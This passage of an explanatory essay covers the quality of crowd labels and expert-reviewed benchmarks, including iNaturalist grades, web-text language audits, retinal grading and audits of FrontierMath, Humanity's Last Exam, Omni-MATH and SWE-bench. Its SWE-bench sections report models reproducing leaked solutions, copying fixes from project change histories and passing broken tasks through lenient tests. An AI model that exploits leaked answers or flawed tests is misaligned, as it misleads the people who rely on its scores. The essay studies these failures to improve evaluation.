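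The rules include some sensible safeguards. If one person says "kingsnake" and another says "rattlesnake", the site labels the record "snakes" until more people identify it. iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* explains that the formula slightly favours dissenters because they often turn out to be correct. Users can also vote that a date or location looks wrong, and the record then loses its grade. In the online discussion *research grade* (2018), iNaturalist's staff described a more elaborate system that would estimate each identifier's skill and each record's risk of error together, much like Dawid–Skene, but the rule published in October 2025 is still based on a count of identifiers.

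iNaturalist has measured how often the grade is right. It drew random samples of records, asked users with a good history in the relevant group to identify them again, and iNaturalist treated their answers as correct. In the second experiment, iNaturalist (2024) estimated that 97% of Research Grade records were right, compared with 79% of those still waiting for confirmation, so the grade does carry information. The third was larger, with 10,000 records and more than 2,750 volunteers, and iNaturalist (2024) put the figure for Research Grade at 95%. The fourth experiment gave 95% again.

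These figures probably make community vetting look somewhat better than it is, because the volunteers came from the same community as the original identifiers and, unlike the radiologists who labelled the Vietnamese X-rays, could see the earlier answers. Some participants worried that volunteers would approve a species they could not recognise themselves.

Outside experts have found similar accuracy for some plants, though. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes a study in which 50 experts checked plant records from three national parks and judged 97% of the Research Grade records correct. Across all the records, 83% of the mistakes were in the right genus. *Quantifying error in occurrence data* (White, Soltis and colleagues, 2023) compared Research Grade records of flowering plants in the southeastern United States with preserved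 specimens in scientific collections. The records, which amateurs and experts vote on online, and the specimens had similar, fairly low error rates.

The averages hide large differences between species. In iNaturalist's third experiment, estimated accuracy for common European fungi was 81%, with a margin from 68% to 91%. After the fourth experiment, with 12,464 Research Grade records checked in total, iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) concluded that its samples of rare species were still too small for confident estimates.

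Community vetting can work well for one species and badly for another. Sherbourne, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Community Science*, checked Research Grade records of small mammals in Ontario. They found an error rate of 0.2% for the star-nosed mole, which is easy to recognize by the ring of fleshy tentacles around its nose. For the northern flying squirrel, which is easily confused with the southern flying squirrel, 19.9% of the records were wrong and another 22.8% had photos that didn't show enough to tell the two species apart. That left about 57% confirmed as correct. More votes would not fix this, because every voter sees the same photos.

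The American water shrew is also hard to identify, yet the researchers found no errors in its 20 or so records, almost all of which career scientists had verified. Users therefore can't tell from the grade whether a record passed a vote among hobbyists or what is effectively expert review.

Voting also can't supply records of species that people rarely photograph. Sherbourne and colleagues sent a flyer to about 215 organisations asking for records, but got no new Research Grade records of the two species that are both rare and easily confused. iNaturalist had three Research Grade records of the woodland vole in Ontario, while other sources supplied 93 more records. Some experts had posted sightings without photos, which cannot reach Research Grade however reliable the observer is.

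iNaturalist also has its own version of the labeller who copies a machine. The site suggests a species for each photo using image-recognition software. According to *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs*, the software typically suggests European or North American species even for photos taken in Brazil, and some users confirm these wrong suggestions. If the person who posts a photo accepts the suggestion and another user clicks "Agree", the record gets two votes but only the software has identified anything. iNaturalist's *When should I agree with someone else's identification?* asks users not to agree unless they can rule out similar species themselves, but the vote count can't show who followed that advice.

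### The 2021 audit of web text

Most people who use a large text collection can read only a few of its languages, so a lot of bad text can go unnoticed, as *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) showed. Its 51 volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages, checked five public collections of web text. For each language in each collection, a volunteer read up to 100 random lines and marked each as usable, in the wrong language, not language at all or, in translation datasets, wrongly translated.

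Of the 205 language samples, 15 had no correct sentences. In CCAligned, a collection of translated text, fewer than half of the sentences were correct for 44 of the 65 languages checked. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in another collection, mC4, was Twi, a language of Ghana. Some translations looked plausible but were false, such as an English sentence naming the British prime minister matched with a Dutch one naming the Dutch prime minister.

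Researchers had already trained and tested models on these collections. They missed the faults partly because they tested mainly on widely spoken languages, and partly because averages over a whole collection can hide problems in smaller languages. In mC4, 72% of sentences were correct when languages were weighted equally, but 93% were correct when sentences were weighted equally, because a few big languages with clean text make up most of the collection. A single quality grade for all of mC4 would therefore have been useless to a Hawaiian speaker, even though it would have looked fine to an English speaker.

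When volunteers who didn't know the language checked CCAligned, they agreed with proficient speakers on whether a line was acceptable 79% of the time. Kreutzer and colleagues take this as strong evidence that non-speakers can do useful checking. That seems right for exposing a terrible dataset, since anyone can spot rows of product codes, but their checks aren't enough to certify a decent one because they can easily miss a fluent sentence that means the wrong thing.

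The problem persists. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) applied the same method to datasets for Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. One native speaker checked 100 examples from each dataset. NLLB, a collection of translations, nominally contains more than 8.5 million pairs of Lombard and English sentences, but 99% of its sample was unusable. In the much newer HPLT 3.0, only 12% of the Lombard sample was correct. With so few examples and one checker, these figures are rough, but most of NLLB's Lombard data would be unusable under any plausible margin of error.

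### What local speakers add

The Lombard audit also found a fault in the good datasets. The sampled translations in FLORES+, a test set for translation software, were all perfect, but about 60% of its Lombard followed western spelling systems and only about 15% eastern ones. The other datasets had almost no usable eastern text. The checker spoke an eastern variety. An outsider would probably have approved the text as clean, correct Lombard, so a translation program could earn a high score while serving eastern speakers in Brescia poorly.

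The best argument for involving communities is that they may know things that no available expert does, such as how people write a language without a standard spelling, or whether a phrase that looks harmless is an insult where they live. Many of the people who carried out the 2021 audit belonged to Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #6* cites Masakhane as an example of a community building datasets that the rest of the field had neglected.

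A project can recruit people with lived experience and then lose what they know by taking a majority vote. If two of five labellers recognise a local slur and the other three don't, the vote labels the comment harmless. The Dawid–Skene model may also rate those two labellers as unreliable. To use their knowledge, the project has to keep their answers separate or send such comments to people who know the dialect.

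There are rarely enough native speakers to vet the data. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web collection covering more than 1,000 languages, and its acknowledgements list nine people who inspected the text in their own languages, along with the contributors to a community labelling project. The shortage also affects test data. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) found that only about 20% of the evaluation data for the least-resourced languages originated in those languages, compared with about 40% for the best-resourced. Most of the rest was translated, and dataset builders often did not record whether their labellers were native speakers.

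*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) proposes auditing each language in a dataset separately. A publisher can advertise work by native speakers and a good overall agreement score even when the data for the smallest language consists of machine translations that one person glanced at. Separate grades would at least show users of each language how good the data in their language is.

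Communities can also keep correcting data long after an expert panel would have finished. During iNaturalist's fourth experiment, one volunteer identified a sea duck whose photo had awaited confirmation for two years. In the third, another volunteer reidentified a salamander as a species he could not find in any earlier record from Mexico. Such corrections appear on the site at once but don't reach copies that people have already downloaded. The withdrawal of LAION-5B didn't reach existing copies either.

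## What does expert review catch, and what does it miss?

Experts can catch mistakes that most contributors would miss, such as a plausible dose that is wrong for children. They also make mistakes, and how many of these end up in the data depends on how a project organises the review.

The cheapest arrangement is single review, in which one expert checks each item, so the project can't tell whether another expert would have disagreed. In independent double review, two experts check each item without seeing each other's answers. This shows where they disagree but not who is right, so the project also needs adjudication, in which either a third expert decides or the reviewers discuss the item until they agree.

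In an audit for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two physicists classified what had gone wrong in each of 196 questions that an AI model had apparently failed. They disagreed on 56 questions, which a third review settled, bringing the total to 448 reviews, or about 2.3 per question. If each question has one right classification, at least one reviewer was wrong in every disagreement, so at least 56 of the 392 original reviews (14%) were wrong. The team could get only one review for another 54 questions. If a second physicist had reviewed those and disagreed equally often, about 15 more classifications would have been disputed.

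### Adjudicating photographs of the eye

An older study shows what discussion between experts can add. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so doctors photograph patients' eyes and grade the damage on a five-step scale from none to "proliferative". Experts often disagree about the grade, and earlier research found kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, of 0.40 to 0.65.

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs independently, then discuss every photograph they had graded differently until they all agreed. Working alone, the specialists had recognised between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the group finally graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote would have recognised 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

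A discussion can beat a vote because one specialist can point out something the other two overlooked. Krause and colleagues also compared the final grades with the majority votes of three general ophthalmologists, which differed on 193 photographs. The most common cause, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Image flaws, such as those left by dust on the lens, accounted for another 20%.

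Some disagreements arose because the specialists were using different rules for how close to the centre of the retina a fatty deposit must be to count as a warning sign of swelling. They discovered this during adjudication, agreed on one rule and reassessed the affected photographs. More votes would not have solved the problem, because the voters would still have been using different rules.

But the specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on. If all three overlooked the same microaneurysm, the mistake stayed in the data and counted as a correct answer, so their true detection rates were probably lower than the reported ones. They also worked from flat photographs, while doctors generally need a three-dimensional image to diagnose swelling of the retina properly.

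Adjudication takes too much specialist time to use on a large training set. Krause and colleagues trained their model on more than 1.6 million photographs. If three specialists spent one minute each on every photograph, the work would take 80,000 hours, or around 40 years for one person, not counting any discussion. The team therefore trained on grades that had not been adjudicated, and adjudicated only the 1,958 test photographs and another 3,737 used to choose the model's settings.

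That small effort changed what the developers could learn about whether sharper images would help the model detect mild or worse disease. Sharper images seemed to improve the model by only about 1% when it was measured against majority votes, but against the adjudicated grades they raised its score from 0.952 to 0.984, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer with only the majority votes might well have decided that sharper images weren't worth the trouble.

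### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems developed with help from more than 60 mathematicians. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and that others reviewed a random subsample a second time. The second reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

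Epoch AI remained fairly confident for the next year. According to its article *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the original estimate was that 7% of problems had errors, and staff knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. The article used 10% as a cautious figure.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid but held back new scores until people had thoroughly checked the flags. The corrected version appeared on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems in the main set of 300 and 12 in the set of 50 especially hard ones. Epoch AI also removed 5 problems from the main set and 7 from the hard one. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%).

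Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". The grading program accepts only the official answer, so if that answer has one wrong sign, the program marks every correct solution wrong. Scores rose for all models after the corrections, but their ranking stayed similar.

The second expert review found errors in 5% of problems, but a later review found that 42% needed correcting or removing. A random sample gives a good estimate of the error rate only if the reviewers recognise errors when they see them. If the benchmark was already as faulty in 2024, the second reviewers recognised about one bad problem in eight. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark has grown since then and the later review may have applied a stricter standard, but those differences seem unlikely to account for most of the gap.

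The AI-assisted review also differed from confident learning, which needs many examples of each label and is of little use for 350 one-off problems. A model can instead try to solve a problem from scratch and compare its result with the official one, which few human reviewers have time to do.

Secrecy may have made the errors last longer, because it kept out thousands of people who might have spotted them. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems, to reduce the risk that models learn the answers in training. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset.

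### Humanity's Last Exam

Experts in dozens of subjects wrote the 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), or HLE, to test the limits of AI models. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited 321 of the chemistry and biology questions using one of its tools and a group of independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers to these questions and supported around 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%, so even experts looking for errors can disagree about how many there are.

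In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in two stages. In Stage I, outside experts judged the question, the official answer and the worked solution separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, which showed where their answers differed from the official one. A second group of experts then weighed the judgments and the models' answers, and kept unchanged only the 668 questions whose wording and answer they found sound.

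Stage II was for questions that looked flawed but repairable. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, AI models sometimes suggested others, and a final group of experts chose or combined them. The corrections had to preserve what each question was meant to test, so the experts couldn't replace a broken question with an easier one. They repaired 1,143 questions. The remaining 689 went into an "uncertain" group, each with a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

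The 73% figure for HLE isn't the share of questions with wrong answers, because some of the repaired questions had a correct answer and only a faulty worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. But many official answers were wrong. For example, one question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the official answer placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem.

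The repairs made a large difference to test scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33% to 43%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 25% to 36%. On the text-only questions whose wording or official answer the experts had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. The seven models with published results on the full exam kept the same ranking, but GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the repaired questions alone.

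### The physics questions

Zhai and colleagues could not resolve about two-thirds of the doubtful physics questions. Ansari and colleagues rechecked HLE's physics questions, matching each one to a physicist who knew the subfield.

The audit began with the 202 questions that had no images. GPT-5.6-Sol, a leading model, failed 98 of them on every attempt, and PhD students then judged the cause of each failure. They attributed 86 failures to defects in the question or the official answer, 4 to the program that marked the answers and only 8 to the model. If the reviewers were right, at least 86 of the 202 questions (about 43%) were faulty. The true share could be higher because nobody audited the 104 questions that the model had apparently answered correctly.

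In one question about the angles between four stars, the official answer was −√2 and the reviewer's was 2 − √2. The question asks for a ratio of two quantities that can never be negative, so anyone who checked the sign would have seen that the official answer was impossible.

After the team removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. Most of the increase comes from dividing by fewer questions. The model had answered about 95 of the 202 questions correctly. If those were all among the 116 that remained, its score would have risen to 82% with no change in how any answer was marked. The new score can therefore be trusted only as far as the reviewers' judgment of the 86 removed questions.

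CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence. Its 50 questions, written by researchers, cover the physics of solids and other condensed matter. Ansari and colleagues had specialists check all 50, whether or not a model had failed them, and found defects in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one, so the old and new scores cover nearly the same questions. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% on the original version to 87% on the corrected one.

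Many of the defects were missing assumptions. In one question about a magnetic material, the official answer depended on the material being a one-dimensional chain, which the question writer didn't state. The writer probably took this for granted, as would a reviewer from the same subfield.

### Why experts miss errors

The mathematics, chemistry and physics questions are exceptionally hard, so we shouldn't expect 40% of expert-reviewed painkiller doses to be wrong. But the causes of the errors aren't limited to hard questions.

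One reason expert review misses errors is that reviewers often read a proposed answer instead of working out their own. Following someone's reasoning is much easier than noticing a step they left out. Deriving the answer would be a better check, but a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. At eight hours each, one mathematician would need 2,800 hours, or about a year and a half, to check the 350 problems once, and would make some mistakes along the way.

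Many reviewers get far less than eight hours. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each HLE question, and the exam's creators didn't require them to check its accuracy fully. The label "expert-reviewed" would apply both to such a question and to one that a specialist had spent two days solving.

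Experts may also be unable to check problems outside their specialism, even within their own field. Epoch AI showed some FrontierMath problems to Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He said they were not really in his area and "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve". If Gowers can't check a problem outside his area, an ordinary mathematics professor is unlikely to do better. Ansari and colleagues audited only 56 of the 70 research-level physics challenges in CritPt because they couldn't find enough people with the right specialism.

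The last cause is that people who build difficult benchmarks often keep only the questions that current models get wrong. A model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong, so this filter keeps those questions while removing good ones.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer. Current models can solve 80% of the 950 sound questions and never give one of the wrong official answers. Removing the questions on which models match the official answer leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. If better models can solve 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 sound questions remain and more than half of the benchmark is faulty, even though the question writers were just as careful.

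Ríos links HLE's high error rate to a filter of this kind. Errors can become concentrated in training data the same way if a developer selects examples that a model gets wrong, hoping to teach it something new. But auditors can also use this effect to decide where to look for errors. Of the 98 HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept failing, 86 (88%) turned out to be faulty.

### Benchmarks in Leipzig

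A group of mathematicians tried to address several of these causes while writing their questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) describes how 49 researchers produced 100 questions in the spring of 2026, mostly during a three-day workshop in Germany. They also filtered for difficulty, accepting a question only if at most three of five AI models could answer it, but their filter was looser than HLE's and several checks followed it.

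Each contributor first entered a question and its answer, and the models attempted the question. The contributor then had to write out a full solution. Its only purpose was to make the contributor think the question through again, since no other contributor would read it and the marking program wouldn't use it. In several cases, the contributor found a mistake.

The audit had three stages. First, all the contributors could see one another's questions and the models' answers, and their discussions led to corrections, some of them major. After the workshop, an AI model checked every question for errors and missing information. It flagged 16 possible problems, which the organisers raised with the authors. This led to 12 revisions, mostly minor, and the removal of 3 questions. Finally, the authors rechecked any question that no model had solved in the first three rounds of testing. By the arithmetic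 above, those questions were the most likely to be faulty.

Stump and colleagues also corrected four answers during testing. Even if no question was corrected twice, the AI review and later testing changed or removed only about 19 questions, compared with 147 of FrontierMath's 350. That looks better, but Stump and colleagues don't count the corrections from the first stage, and FrontierMath also looked fine after its initial checks.

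Another reason to trust most of the Leipzig answers is that by the end of September 2026, at least one model had reached the official answer on 99 of the 100 questions. The authors had tried to choose answers that nobody could guess, such as a long polynomial. If an author and a model independently arrive at the same polynomial, both are probably right. Agreement is weaker evidence for the few questions that had only a handful of possible answers, and it's no evidence where the author had already changed the official answer to match a model's.

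### Does AI-assisted review favour the models?

Of the four answers that the Leipzig team corrected during testing, three were changed to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. This raises a reasonable objection to AI-assisted review. A tired expert could accept a model's persuasive but mistaken argument against the official answer, and the mistake would become the new official answer. Later models that make the same mistake would then get full marks for it, and people would think the benchmark had improved.

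Rising scores can't settle the matter, because they would rise in either case. Models from many companies gained on HLE-Verified, but this is only slightly reassuring, since models trained on similar text may share mistakes. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes two of the models they tested. They published full results for only one, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It gained about as much as its competitors, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it in particular.

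The physics audits are a better test because their reviewers followed different procedures. For HLE's physics questions, reviewers saw the official answer, GPT-5.6-Sol's answer and a preliminary review by an AI model. For CMT-Benchmark, Ansari and colleagues asked the specialists to outline their own approach before reading the official solution. If reviewers were simply deferring to GPT-5.6-Sol, it should have gained more than its rivals, especially on HLE.

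| Model | Gain on HLE's physics questions | Gain on CMT-Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31 points | 26 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29 points | 32 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 points | 28 points |

GPT-5.6-Sol gained the most on HLE, but it would have done so even with perfect reviewers, because the team removed only questions that the model had failed. On CMT-Benchmark, where specialists checked everything, it gained the least of the three. This is evidence against the objection, but it is not decisive, because the specialists could use AI tools if they verified the results themselves.

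CritPt is harder to interpret because its official answers are secret, so the specialists had to derive their own. Measured against these, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% on the 56 audited challenges before anyone had repaired the wording, compared with its published score of 32% on all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in how the answers were marked, and they did find marking programs on other benchmarks that rejected correct answers. But the gap could also be partly due to wrong official answers or to specialists who relied too heavily on AI. It isn't possible to separate these explanations without the official answers.

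The objection can be partly right even when the review is well worth doing. Take 1,000 questions with 50 wrong official answers. A model flags 40 of these and proposes the right correction, but it also flags 100 sound answers because of its own mistakes. Experts accept 90% of the good flags and 10% of the bad ones. They fix 36 wrong answers and spoil 10 right ones, which leaves 24 errors instead of 50. The benchmark is now twice as accurate. Yet the 10 new errors all agree with the model, whereas at least 40 of the original 50 counted against it. (These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often experts accept a bad flag.)

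A project can measure that rate by planting false flags on questions with well-established answers and counting how many the experts accept. The best protection against bad flags is probably to have experts attempt each question before they see the model's argument, though this is expensive. Consulting the question's author also helps, because the author may know why the official answer is right. In the fourth Leipzig correction, the author agreed that the original answer was wrong but reached a different answer from the model's, as one would hope from someone who was actually checking.

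Zhai and colleagues also required experts, not models, to make the final decision, and didn't count even unanimous agreement between models as proof. A question needed positive evidence that it was sound, and finding nothing wrong with it wasn't enough. The "uncertain" group mattered too, because an expert who has to choose between the official answer and the model's will sometimes choose the model's for lack of a better option.

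None of these rules helps when the model's answer matches an incorrect official answer, because nothing draws attention to the error. To find such errors, a project has to check a random sample of the questions that no model flagged, or check every question, as the specialists did with CMT-Benchmark. It should also test the corrected benchmark on models that were not used in the review.

Finally, other people should be able to inspect the corrections. Zhai and colleagues published their repaired questions with notes on what they had changed, so anyone who suspects that a model's output led the experts to a wrong correction can check. Epoch AI can't do the same for FrontierMath without revealing the problems, so outsiders have to trust most of its 135 corrections without checking them.

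## What does passing a benchmark certify?

People mostly use FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam to compare models, but they also use benchmarks to decide which models to approve. A pass supports only the claim that one version of a model, run with particular settings, reached a stated score on one test under one scoring method. If any of these changes, the evidence no longer applies, even if the model keeps its name.

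A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the test settings. The software-repair test SWE-bench requires a scaffold, a program that lets the model open files and run commands. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems in a smaller version of the test with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. A certificate that named GPT-4 but not the scaffold would therefore be of very little use to a buyer.

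Scores on the same benchmark can also come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch AI uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems because the rest don't run reliably on its computers. It also reports that developers gave GPT-5's score on 477 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489. The missing problems probably make little difference, but a buyer comparing two published scores should know about them.

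### How precise is a score?

Suppose a model that answers questions about medicines needs 95% to be approved, and it gets exactly 475 out of 500 questions right. Those 500 are a sample of everything users might ask, and another 500 would give a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 500) = 0.0097

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 percentage points, on either side of the score, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 93.1% to 96.9%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions. The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users will ask, which is rarely true.

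A model whose true accuracy is 93% has about a 4% chance of scoring 95% or more on such a test. That may be an acceptable risk if the developer gets one attempt. But with 20 attempts, each on new questions, the same model has a better than even chance of passing at least once. A certificate should therefore state how many attempts the developer made.

The interval also does not account for errors in the answer key. Suppose 15 of the 500 official answers are wrong. If 15 of the model's 25 apparent mistakes were correct answers to those questions, it answered 490 questions correctly, or 98%. If it instead matched all 15 wrong answers, it answered only 460 correctly, or 92%. A longer test would not narrow this range if its key had the same error rate.

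The score also does not measure how serious the mistakes are. The 25 wrong answers might be about the colour of a tablet or a fatal dose.

### Scoring errors

A test can give the wrong score even when its answer key is perfect, because answers can be marked incorrectly. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but free-form answers usually need a second model, called a judge, to decide whether they match the official answer.

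*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examined the questions and judges of Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level math problems. A mathematician reviewed every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as non-standard, mostly because they required a proof, an estimate or a picture.

One problem was to find the perimeter of a figure that the dataset didn't include. GPT-5 noted that the figure was missing and asked for it. The judge marked this wrong because the official answer was 23, whereas a guess could have been marked correct. A medical test with the same flaw would penalise a model for asking a child's weight before suggesting a dose.

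Ballon and colleagues then gave the remaining 4,181 problems to five models. Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original judge, and GPT-5 mini each marked the answers. The choice of judge changed the ranking, with Gemini 3 Pro moving into first place under GPT-5 mini. The two judges' scores differed most on the hardest problems, by 12 points for one model.

To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers that the judges had marked differently. Excluding cases where the dataset was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of these disagreements. When it was wrong, it had usually failed to recognise that two expressions were equal, in one case because GPT-5 had simplified a fraction differently.

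The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%, yet gave it almost the same overall score. Most of the disagreements must have cancelled out, so anyone who compared only the totals would have concluded that the judges were interchangeable.

GPT-5 mini also makes mistakes. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The official answer lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general answer that included this pair, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been told to treat the official answer as correct. The study probably missed other errors like this, since the mathematicians checked only the answers on which the judges disagreed.

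### How SWE-bench Verified lapsed

SWE-bench Verified shows how a benchmark can earn a high quality tier and later lose it. Each problem in the original SWE-bench comes from a bug report or feature request that developers of an open-source project have already resolved. The model gets the report and the code, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. It passes if its fix satisfies those tests and doesn't break anything else.

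In 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the problems. Three people checked each problem, and a serious objection from any of them removed it. They rejected 68.3% of the problems, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests could fail a valid fix. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining problems and called them "Verified". GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the Verified set.

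By early 2026 the best models were scoring around 80% on SWE-bench Verified and improving slowly. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

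The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the model had no way of knowing. One test accepted a fix only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

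The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 kept failing. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. That is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, and nobody audited the other 362 problems. Those are less likely to have overly strict tests, since o3 usually passed them, but some of their tests may be too lenient.

If the 82 faulty problems have no fair solution, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room for a better model to score higher. A score of 90% would be suspicious, because the model would have to meet requirements it could not have learned from the task.

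Some models had learned about unclear test requirements elsewhere. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. This is leakage, since the bug reports and fixes had been on the public internet for years.

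To check for leakage more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each problem for up to 15 rounds. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, gave details of the bug report and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI had warned of this risk when it released the benchmark in 2024.

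Ballon and colleagues found a possible case of leakage in Omni-MATH. One problem asks for the smallest positive whole number that doesn't appear in any question at a 2023 competition. Nobody could work this out without seeing the question papers, but GPT-5 gave the right answer, though it may have been a lucky guess.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". But no authority can revoke the scores companies have already published, so an old announcement can still mislead a buyer who hasn't heard about the audit.

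OpenAI sells some of the models that the benchmark tests, so it has an interest in blaming the benchmark for their failures. But it had helped create the benchmark it criticised, and it published examples of leakage in its own model. The faulty tests it describes are public, so others can check them.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has 731 public tasks and covers several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, had also adopted it for a public dashboard intended to inform discussions of AI safety, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

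The best score on the new benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five per task, separately reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%). They did not review the other 445 tasks, which may include more broken ones.

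If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least roughly a tenth of the benchmark. It could pass them because some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. Strict tests lower scores and lenient tests raise them, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct a published score.

Leakage was a problem here too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Epoch AI's version of SWE-bench Verified guards against this by deleting the later history and blocking internet access.

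OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark about five months after making it. It had checked the benchmark for leakage before recommending it and found less than in SWE-bench Verified, but that result was not evidence that the tests were fair.

### AILuminate's five grades

AILuminate is closer to an ordinary certificate because it turns a score into a grade that a non-technical buyer can use. MLCommons, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. It tests whether a chatbot resists requests for harmful content in 12 categories, such as violent crime, hate, self-harm and privacy. According to MLCommons, the official test in each language has 12,000 private prompts, with another 12,000 available for practice.

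In *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a group of specially trained models flags the chatbot's responses that break the rules. The chatbot's grade usually depends on how its share of violating responses compares with that of a reference system.

| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
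| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference system's share |

The reference comes from the two best-performing systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons takes the worse of their two scores, overall and for each category of harm.

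Most of the grades are relative to a reference system, so a chatbot's grade can fall even if the chatbot doesn't change. Suppose 2% of the reference system's responses are violations. A chatbot with a 1.8% violation rate gets "Good". If better small models later bring the reference rate down to 1%, the same chatbot gets "Fair". This puts pressure on developers to improve, but buyers need the underlying percentages to compare grades from different years.

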